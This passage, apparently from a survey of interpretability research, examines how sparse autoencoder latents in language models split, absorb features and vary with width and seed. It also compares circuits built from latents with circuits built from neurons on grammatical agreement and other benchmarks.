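Splitting occurs when a narrow SAE has one latent for a concept and a wider SAE divides the same concept among several. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied splitting with a spelling task in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and had it give the first letter of another word. Every word's first letter is known, so it is easy to check when a latent for a letter should fire. For comparison, they trained a linear probe to read the first letter from the model's activations.

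In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent fired on lower-case words beginning with L and another on upper-case ones. Both are easy to label, so this split does readers little harm. Splitting can even help. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

Splitting a concept across several latents can remove it from the circuit when researchers rank latents by attribution score and apply a threshold. Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent for a concept, and it scores 6 on every prompt. A wider SAE splits it into six latents, each of which fires on a different sixth of the prompts and scores 6 there, so each averages 1 over all prompts. A threshold of 1.5 removes all six but keeps the single latent for an unrelated concept that averages 2, so the circuit omits the more important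 concept. The same thing happens on a single prompt if six related latents are active together and contribute 1 each.

A concept spread over many neurons can fall below a threshold in the same way. But the model determines how a concept is spread over neurons, while the split among latents can change when someone trains a wider SAE.

### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should, because a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

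The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction along the probe. The "short" latent therefore carried the information that the word starts with S. Shi and colleagues point out that this intervention establishes absorption for one latent in one SAE.

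The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such latents. Let $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". Every occurrence of "short" contains both directions, so the SAE must reconstruct $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$. With a separate latent for each direction, the penalty on total activation is 2. A single latent with direction $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the penalty instead counts active latents, it falls from 2 to 1.

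Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present. The other two latents were unaffected.

Absorption moves attribution to a latent with a misleading label. Suppose the model's activation on "short" contains both directions with strength 1, and the output measure has a gradient of 2 along $\mathbf{w}_1$ and 0 along $\mathbf{w}_2$. With separate latents, "starts with S" scores 2 and "short" scores 0. Absorption swaps these scores. A reader would then conclude that the model had memorised the spelling of this word, although the model's activation and gradient are the same in both cases.

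To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for that letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 0.35. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure misses cases where absorption is split among several latents or the general latent still activates weakly. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17, because attention has already copied the letter information to a later token by then.

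### Words that start with E

A short case study measured how often a small circuit would omit the most important latent on the same spelling task. It scored the latents of one layer-5 SAE in a Gemma model on 5,000 prompts that all had the answer E. On average, two latents scored about ten times as high as any other, so a small circuit would probably keep only those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a different latent had the highest score.

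The evidence for absorption, which seems the obvious explanation, is weak. An absorbing latent should share some of the general latents' direction. The top latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the two main latents in only 6% of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the SAE. The study suggests that these top latents may be backups that promote E when the main ones don't, but it didn't test this.

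The study shows that a latent's average score can hide which latent matters most for a particular word, but it covers only one letter, one layer and one SAE. The 20% figure doesn't measure a loss of circuit faithfulness, because the study defines a failure by the scores alone and doesn't run the two-latent circuit to see whether it gives the wrong letter.

### Width and sparsity

Some researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on GPT-2, using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

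Inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one improved the reconstruction in some cases and made it worse in others. The latents that improved it captured something the smaller SAE had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", and nothing in the SAE with 768 latents resembled it. The latents that made the reconstruction worse duplicated what the smaller SAE already had.

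The larger SAEs were more complete, but their latents were not basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions.

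Sparsity encourages an SAE to combine features into a single latent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents needs two of them to describe a blue square, while one with nine latents can use a single "blue square" latent. If "blue" has an attribution score of 4 and "square" has a score of −3, the combined latent scores 1. The total is the same, but the wider SAE doesn't show that the shape counted against the output, and a threshold of 1.5 would drop the combined latent.

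The sparsity of an SAE affects the kinds of errors its latents make. Chanin and colleagues found that in SAEs with few active latents, first-letter latents tended to fire rarely on the wrong words but miss many of the right ones. With many active latents, the opposite was true. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts without changing the meaning and checked whether the same latents stayed active. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but lowered the chance that a rare latent stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497. Changing the width alone had little effect on whether latents stayed active.

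The latents that dropped out were mostly close to the cutoff, so rewording a prompt may change the list of scored latents even if the model treats both versions alike. Common latents were much more stable.

### Different random seeds

The random seed affects which latents an SAE learns, even when the width, sparsity and data are the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. They paired up the latents from the two SAEs and found that only 42% were shared, meaning that the pair's encoder vectors and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

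The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained from different seeds, shared 30% of their latents. Wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Latents with no match in the other SAE were harder to describe on average, but many had clear descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. A researcher using the other SAE could not find this latent in any attribution.

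*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* extends the comparison from single latents to the connections between them. Li trained SAEs for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with six seeds. For each seed, an attribution graph recorded how strongly each latent in the first layer affects each latent in the second. Li then wrote every encoder and decoder vector of one seed as a combination of a few vectors from another, and used these combinations to rebuild the first seed's graph from the second's.

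On the latents active in the first seed, this rebuilt the graph with a score of 0.85, measured by squared size, where 1 would be a perfect match. But an attribution graph normally includes only active latents. When Li also restricted the second seed's graph to its own active latents, the score fell to 0.47. Restoring the 10% of its inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a random 10%.

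The two seeds therefore contain much of the same information about how the layers connect, but their cutoffs leave out different parts of it. Pairing latents one to one also works poorly, scoring 0.22 on the whole graph, including inactive latents, compared with 0.57 for combinations of latents. These results come from a very small model. Li also compared two runs with the same initial weights but a different order of training data. Restricting the graph to active latents lowered the score by 0.34 there, compared with 0.38 between seeds.

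### Readable latents from nearly random directions

When two SAEs give different explanations, it is unsafe to trust one because its latents are more readable, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared normal SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. One version froze the decoder directions at random values, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

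The table shows results for SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a profession; guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
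|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In an automated test of readability, using a latent's description to identify the texts that activated it was 88% accurate for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% accurate for the normal SAE.

The soft-frozen SAE could learn more than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a new direction, so it could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves less than 10% of the squared length for a new direction, probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68.

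The encoder matters more than the decoder for readability, because the readability test depends only on when a latent fires. Both versions with restricted decoders had fully trained encoders. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Readability scores can therefore detect some training failures, but they can't show that the model uses a decoder direction.

With an SAE, a score for a largely arbitrary decoder direction can come with a convincing label, which is a particular problem for attribution. Latents were highly readable in earlier comparisons with neurons, but this is weak evidence that they are the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

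### Different latents, same subspace

Different SAEs may capture the same content and differ only in how they divide it. Suppose part of an activation lies in a plane, at $(3, 1)$, and the gradient in that plane is $(1, -1)$. One SAE has latents along the two axes, and another has latents rotated by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct this part exactly.

| SAE | Latent direction | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
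| First | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| First | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Second | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 0 |
| Second | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 2 |

The scores add up to 2 for both SAEs. The first SAE shows one latent supporting the output and another opposing it, while the second shows a single supporting latent. If the model uses the plane as a whole, neither account is more correct.

Some concepts may well form curves or surfaces in a model's activations. GPT-2, for instance, arranges the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that different sets of latents can cover such a shape equally well, so different training seeds should be expected to produce different latents.

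Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. The average latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is well above the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, but these SAEs were smaller and only decoder directions had to match. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, while about 10% of the latents reappeared in at most 5% of them.

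The unstable latents tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every SAE. Ablating them worsened the reconstruction and the next-token loss much less than ablating a quarter as many stable latents. An artificial dataset showed how latents can be unstable yet stay in the same region. When 20 of its 100 features lay in one plane, SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently each time, while they found the other 80 features reliably.

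This is a good reason not to dismiss unstable latents as noise, but it doesn't determine which latent an explanation should name. The shared region had an effective size of about 60% of the activation's dimensions, or more than 450 in GPT-2, so locating an effect within it explains very little. Latents with a small effect on average loss may still have a large effect on some answers. Unstable latents often responded to surface features such as word fragments, which spelling tasks depend on.

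Korznikov and colleagues object that if latents had meaning only in groups, this would undermine the main uses of SAEs, because researchers label and steer latents one at a time. When they let a probe use five latents instead of one, normal SAEs still beat the best random version by only 3% to 8%. This only partly tests whether latents have meaning in groups, because five latents chosen to predict a concept may not span the subspace that represents it.

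In one case, stability across seeds distinguished real structure from random structure when readability did not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents were easy to label, as in the shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues, but few reappeared from one seed to the next.

### What a user can do

One remedy is to add up the scores of related latents before applying a threshold. As with the sum over all units, the total depends only on the group's combined contribution to the activation, relative to the baseline. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives formal models of splitting and absorption in which this contribution stays the same, so the group's score does too. The six split latents together score 6 again, and "starts with S" and "short" together score 2 whether or not absorption has occurred.

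Choosing the groups is the hard part. Grouping latents with similar decoder directions can reveal splits, but it would miss the "short" latent, whose similarity to the S probe was only 0.12. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) warns that grouping latents that fire together can merge separate concepts that often occur together. Researchers should also choose the groups before they see the scores, since otherwise they could keep adding latents until a favoured concept passes the threshold.

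If the concept is known in advance, a linear probe can help find absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the warning sign: the probe responds strongly, but the concept's latent is inactive, and a different latent that points partly along the probe's direction is active. Training the probe requires labelled examples, so this method can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

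Another option is to repeat the attribution with SAEs of several widths and seeds, and compare the contributions of groups of latents instead of looking for identical latents. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing one that suits the task. Comparing seeds is harder because most users rely on published SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and Li had to train new SAEs because no public release included a second seed.

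Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds can't rule out absorption, because the sparsity penalty pushes all of them towards it. Choosing the most stable type of SAE also sacrifices some reconstruction accuracy. Almost all latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs reappeared in at least some other seeds, but at similar sparsity they explained about 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK SAEs.

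Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided that drawback by initializing a new SAE with the latents that recurred most often across many TopK SAEs, then training it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. However, the method needs several trained SAEs for every layer, and they did not test whether attributions over the new latents are more consistent across runs.

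## Latents and neurons compared on the same tasks

Latents depend on the width and random seed of the SAE, while a model's neurons don't, so latents need some advantage to justify using them. The advantage researchers have measured most directly is that a small number of latents seemed to explain behaviour that took a very large number of neurons to explain. In later experiments on the same task, researchers traced most of the enormous difference seen in 2024 to the choice of baseline and attribution method.

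### The agreement benchmark

Most of these comparisons use a benchmark that Marks and colleagues built by adapting sentences from an earlier study of grammar in language models. Each item is a pair of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The model has to continue each opening with the matching verb form.

| Template | Opening and correct verb | Contrasting opening and correct verb |
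|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

In the last two templates, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. "Cars" is plural in both versions of the last example, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would answer "have" both times. To get both right, a model has to identify the subject and make the verb agree with it despite the noun in between.

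The output measure is the logit difference between the two verb forms, as in the earlier examples. Marks and colleagues use log-probabilities, which give the same difference because the normalising constant cancels.

To find a circuit, researchers keep the units whose average scores on a set of training pairs exceed a threshold, counting the same unit at two token positions as two units. They then use mean ablation to measure the circuit's faithfulness and completeness on held-out pairs. Repeating this with different thresholds shows how faithfulness and completeness change with circuit size.

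The circuit only has to distinguish singular from plural, because mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, including the rest of their grammar.

### The result of 2024

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 latents and error nodes explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 "neurons" explained half. The later version of the paper adds Gemma-2-2B, where Marks and colleagues needed about 500 nodes to explain most of the behaviour and about 50,000 "neurons" to explain half. The latent circuits were therefore at least 15 times smaller in Pythia-70M and at least 100 times smaller in Gemma-2-2B. Completeness showed a similar gap. Ablating a few nodes from the latent circuits eliminated the behaviour, even with every error node left in place, but in Gemma-2-2B eliminating it from the "neuron" circuits required ablating thousands of "neurons".

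As in the readability ratings, these "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs, so the comparison included no MLP neurons. It was fair with respect to location, because the SAEs were applied to the same vectors.

The way nodes were counted also favoured the latents, because an error node counts as one node although it holds a whole vector. Vectors in Pythia-70M have 512 coordinates, so three error nodes hold about as many numbers as the neuron circuit's 1,500 coordinates. Vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, so 22 error nodes are enough to match 50,000 coordinates.

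An error node counts for less than 512 coordinates of the full activation, since the errors hold only a small part of the variance. Still, Marks and colleagues agree that error nodes can't be fairly compared with single coordinates. The circuits also fail without the residual stream's error nodes, as described earlier, so the figure of 100 nodes depends on a few nodes that nobody can interpret.

### Reading the MLP one step earlier

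Arora and colleagues reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs per template. They used the Llama Scope SAEs for the latents, with eight latents for every coordinate. They built separate circuits for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. They also added the neurons inside the MLP blocks (read before the down projection), which Marks and colleagues had left out.

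When attribution was done with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. There were also more neurons to choose from, since each block in this model has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates.

The down projection is just a matrix, so the MLP output contains nothing that the neurons don't already contain. The large difference between the two comes from how the same content is divided into units. Suppose one neuron responds to plural subjects and adds 4 to the logit difference. Its output vector generally has a nonzero component along all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output. If the effect is spread evenly over them, each coordinate scores about 0.001, and it takes 2,048 coordinates to recover half of the neuron's effect.

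Real neurons won't spread their effects so evenly, but the scores Arora and colleagues measured fit this account. Neurons had a wider range of scores than the other representations, with more extreme values, so a circuit built from the top-ranked neurons accumulates the effect faster. The researchers suggest this is because neurons, unlike the coordinates of the output, form a privileged basis.

The highest-scoring coordinates of the MLP outputs came mostly from the last two layers, just before the model outputs its verb, while high-scoring neurons were spread more evenly across layers. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons at the subject and the preposition were mainly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17, for example, fired on plural nouns in several languages. The neurons at the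 last token were mainly in late layers and tracked the form of the verb. A circuit confined to the last two layers would miss the earlier step of tracking the noun's number.

### Changing the attribution method

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of latents. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which takes its gradient from a partly linear copy of the model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and the latents of MLP outputs closed. The researchers used the copy only to score units, and ran the final test by ablating units in the original model, so a good result can't be an artefact of the copy.

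RelP helped latents less than it helped neurons. Circuits of MLP-output latents improved slightly, and circuits of residual-stream latents didn't improve. So part of the neurons' apparent weakness came from how researchers ranked them. Arora and colleagues point to earlier evidence that integrated gradients are noisy in deep models, and they used only 10 integration steps.

This result is a reason for caution about every circuit size in this literature. Integrated gradients could have selected the same 200 neurons but failed to rank them highest. A measured circuit size is only the smallest that one method found, so a better way of choosing latents might shrink the latent circuits too. The result shows that neurons can match latents under the methods tried so far, but not that the two are equally sparse regardless of method.

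Arora and colleagues also tried attribution without the contrasting sentences, which are hard to write for many behaviours. They gave the attribution methods only the original openings and used zero as the baseline, but tested the circuits as before. Neurons produced considerably smaller circuits than the other representations, including latents. RelP again found better circuits than integrated gradients. The ordering was the same when they tested with zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

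The replications on Gemma 2 models support the first finding more firmly than the second. In Gemma-2-2B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates, and Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern. But Arora and colleagues describe the Gemma neurons as competitive with latents and approaching their performance, a weaker result than the parity they report for Llama. They tried SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, and the width made little difference to the size of the latent circuits.

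Even a short list of neurons can have a complicated diagram of connections. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to find the connections, and the best method needed about 100,000 edges to keep more than 80% of the behaviour. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Which comparisons are like for like

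The experiments differ in where the units are located and in how they treat the error. The last row of the table refers to Li and Subramani's study of circuit consistency, discussed below.

| Comparison | Same location? | Error nodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues: latents against coordinates | Yes, whole layer | Allowed, one node each | Latent circuits at least 15 to 100 times smaller |
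| Arora and colleagues: neurons against MLP-output coordinates | Yes, before and after one matrix | None needed | Neuron circuits about 100 times smaller |
| Arora and colleagues: neurons against MLP-output latents | Yes, MLP only | Allowed for latents | Latents somewhat ahead with integrated gradients, about equal with RelP |
| Li and Subramani: neurons against residual-stream latents | No | Held fixed | Similar on most measures |

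Only the comparison in the third row bears on the choice between neurons and latents, because both kinds of unit there describe what the MLP blocks add and the test treats everything else in the same way. The test also favors the latents. Arora and colleagues included an error node in the circuit whenever its score passed the threshold, and in Llama 3.1 8B each of these nodes stands for 4,096 coordinates. The neurons had no error nodes and still matched the latents. However, the latents came from one family of SAEs, and better SAEs might have done better.

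The "MLP only" restriction also limits what the figure of 200 neurons means. When a circuit's units are MLP neurons, the ablation leaves the attention blocks running, and the circuit size doesn't include them. An MLP neuron works on one token at a time, so in "The secretaries near the cars", only attention can carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the token where the model picks its verb. The 200 neurons are therefore enough for nearly all of the behaviour given a full set of working attention heads. The whole-layer circuits of Marks and colleagues did not have this advantage, because the residual stream carries everything that attention writes. Their 100 latents are therefore not directly comparable with the 200 neurons, and the models differ too.

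### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Agreement needs little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also looked at a question with two steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced how a Claude model answers this question in 2025, using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and approximate the MLP blocks. They found groups of latents for each step.

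On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, attribution with RelP identified 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues then selected 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups matched the categories from the Claude study, although that study used a different model and different units.

They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. The sixth, the states group, had no such effect. A single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 played the same role across 50 similar questions. Changing its strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most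 of them.

This is good evidence that neurons can represent an intermediate step that never appears in the output. It is weaker evidence about how neurons compare with latents, because nobody traced the same question through latents of the same model. The selection also favored the neurons. Arora and colleagues first removed 12 neurons by hand that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and seemed uninformative about the task. People then chose the 23 neurons in the diagram, 9% of those that attribution returned, because their descriptions made sense. A latent circuit would also look tidy if people left out the 91% of latents that they couldn't interpret.

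In a similar exercise on two-digit addition, they searched for neurons whose attribution scores revealed the last digit of the answer, and found at least one good neuron for each of the ten digits. The Anthropic researchers had found latents of the same kind with transcoders, and earlier work had found such neurons.

### Locating a known variable

Another way to compare units is to test which of them hold a particular piece of information. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this as part of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, models and scores for interpretability methods.

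One task uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with brown as option D. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer (fourth) and then looks up the letter there. To test whether some units hold the position, the experiment takes their values from another prompt, in which the right answer is second and the options have different letters, and copies them into the first prompt. If the units hold the position and nothing else, the model should now answer B, the letter of the second option in the original question. If they hold the letter itself, it should answer with the right letter from the other prompt. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model answers as the hypothesis predicts.

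Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose the best units for each variable, either from residual stream coordinates or from the latents of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. For comparison, they also used distributed alignment search, which learns new directions for each variable, and tried swapping the whole vector. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over layers.

| Variable and model | Learned directions | Coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector |
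|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions, Gemma-2-2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Answer position, colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Answer position, science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carrying the one in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The benchmark has results for both latents and coordinates on 16 combinations of model and variable. Coordinates had the higher average in all 16, by 1 to 14 points. If we take only the best layer for each method, latents score higher in three of the 16, each time by one point.

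The learned directions beat the coordinate axes in all but one of these cases, so the variables mostly lie along directions that aren't aligned with the axes. SAEs are meant for this situation, but their directions did worse than the axes. Part of a variable may be in the reconstruction error, or the variable may be split among latents in a way that doesn't work well with the swap. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

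This result is a setback for latents, but a narrower one than it first appears. Mueller and colleagues call any dimension of a hidden vector a neuron, so the units that beat the latents were again coordinates, not neurons in the MLP blocks. The score also doesn't depend on how many units the mask keeps, so a mask that needs 1,000 coordinates can beat one that needs five latents, even though a person could interpret only the second. That is why coordinates do well here but badly in the agreement benchmark, where the number of units matters.

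The test also starts from a variable that someone has already named. With labelled examples of that variable, learning a direction for it worked better than using either latents or neurons. Latents would have to prove useful on questions where nobody knows the variable in advance, which the benchmark doesn't include.

A later competition on the same benchmark did not change this comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part about known variables, and both of its methods extended the learned directions with nonlinear functions. On Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find a variable that the model doesn't contain, so such high scores need further checks.

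Arora and colleagues tested RelP with Llama 3.1 8B on the benchmark's other part, where circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The score is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP scored 0.08, the same as ordinary attribution patching, and the best version of integrated gradients scored 0.10. RelP's large benefit for neurons in the agreement task therefore doesn't carry over to coarser units.

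### Whether the circuit stays the same

The circuits so far are averages over many sentences, so they can look tidy even if the model uses different units on each input. In the 2025 competition, one successful circuit-finding entry discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data, which suggests that some attribution results are unstable.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this directly. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, picking the right name in a sentence and answering school science questions. The models were five open ones with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as the circuit $C_i$ for that example. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is then

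$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's circuit has 1,000 units and 40 of them belong to the task's circuit, its reuse is 4%.

They also measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit with how much it loses when they ablate another task's circuit. If addition loses 60 points in the first case and an average of 30 in the second, the specificity gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means that a task's own circuit is no more important to it than other tasks' circuits are on average.

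Attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific. With integrated gradients, their median reuse was 88.6% and their average specificity gap was 0.7 points, because mostly the same MLP blocks appeared in the circuits for every task. Neurons were more specific but less consistent, with a median reuse of 3.9% and an average gap of 29.4 points. The contrast was similar with RelP, and with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

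Li and Subramani tested whether latents combine the two virtues in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs on the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. The percentages below are averages over the six tasks, and the specificity gap is relative to each task's normal accuracy.

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse (%) | Specificity gap (%) | Average size of a task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4 | 29.7 | 2,242 |
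| SAE latents | 17.3 | 28.3 | 226 |

Heads and MLP blocks had at least 91% reuse on every task and no specificity gap. Latents were therefore much closer to neurons than to these larger components. Most of the difference in reuse between latents and neurons comes from addition, where latents reached 41% and neurons 4%. Over the other five tasks, reuse averaged about 13% for latents and 10% for neurons. On the three tasks where Li and Subramani also tried SAEs with four times as many latents, reuse stayed the same or fell slightly.

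In the last column, ablating 226 latents did about as much damage as ablating 2,242 neurons, but this doesn't establish that latents give smaller circuits after all, because the study selected a percentage of units rather than a fixed number. Latents that don't change between an example and its contrasting version get no score, so the top 10% came from roughly 11,000 to 31,000 latents per example, compared with nearly 240,000 neurons. This made the latent circuits for single examples 8 to 22 times smaller from the start. A fair test of size would shrink the neuron circuits until the damage began to fall.

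The latents and neurons were also in different parts of the model. Ablating a latent in the residual stream removes part of the combined output of earlier layers, including their attention blocks, while ablating a neuron removes only what that neuron adds. The study held the SAE's reconstruction error fixed, so ablating latents couldn't remove any task information in that error, which contained 53% of the variance at layer 22. It isn't obvious whether these differences favour latents or neurons overall.

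Low reuse of latents across examples is not always a defect. In the name-picking task, ablating the 256 latents that the examples had in common left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top latents made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while those that determine the name differ from one example to the next. An explanation of why the model chose "Mary" should include a unit for Mary, and that unit will not recur in a sentence about Alice.

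Low reuse of neurons is also consistent with the result on agreement. Ten per cent of Gemma-2-2B's neurons is about 24,000, and most of these probably have scores close to the cutoff, where small changes in wording could change which neurons are selected. The 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B ranked highest on average over 300 pairs, and they worked on sentences outside the training set. Reuse stayed low when Li and Subramani kept only 1% of neurons, but that is still more than 2,000.

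They also compared the neuron circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task. On average, only 16% of the neurons that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both. This result is more worrying for anyone who turns to neurons to escape the arbitrariness of SAEs, because even though the neurons are fixed, which ones end up in the explanation still depends heavily on the attribution method.

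### How much of the early advantage is left

For MLP blocks, the choice of baseline accounts for most of the gap reported in 2024. Both studies of agreement tested Gemma-2-2B. In one, latents beat coordinates by at least 100 to 1, and in the other, neurons beat MLP-output coordinates by about 100 to 1. These ratios don't establish that latents and neurons perform equally, because the first set of circuits covered whole layers and the second only the MLP blocks, but they show that a hundredfold advantage over coordinates is not unique to SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons remained somewhat behind latents after the change of baseline, and changing the attribution method closed the remaining gap.

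The correction doesn't apply to SAEs trained on the residual stream or attention outputs, which have no neurons of their own. The ready-made alternatives to latents there are coordinates, which make poor circuits, and whole attention heads, which Li and Subramani found in the circuits of unrelated tasks. The case for latents is therefore stronger there than in the MLP blocks, where neurons are already good units.

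Agreement is also an easy case for any method. The circuit has to convey one binary property in short sentences with a fixed pattern. Researchers can write a perfect contrasting sentence, and they know from grammar what they expect to find. Misaligned answers, which are the subject of some of the most promising work with latents, have none of these advantages. Nobody has compared neurons and latents on such a behaviour while keeping the attribution method, location and treatment of errors the same.

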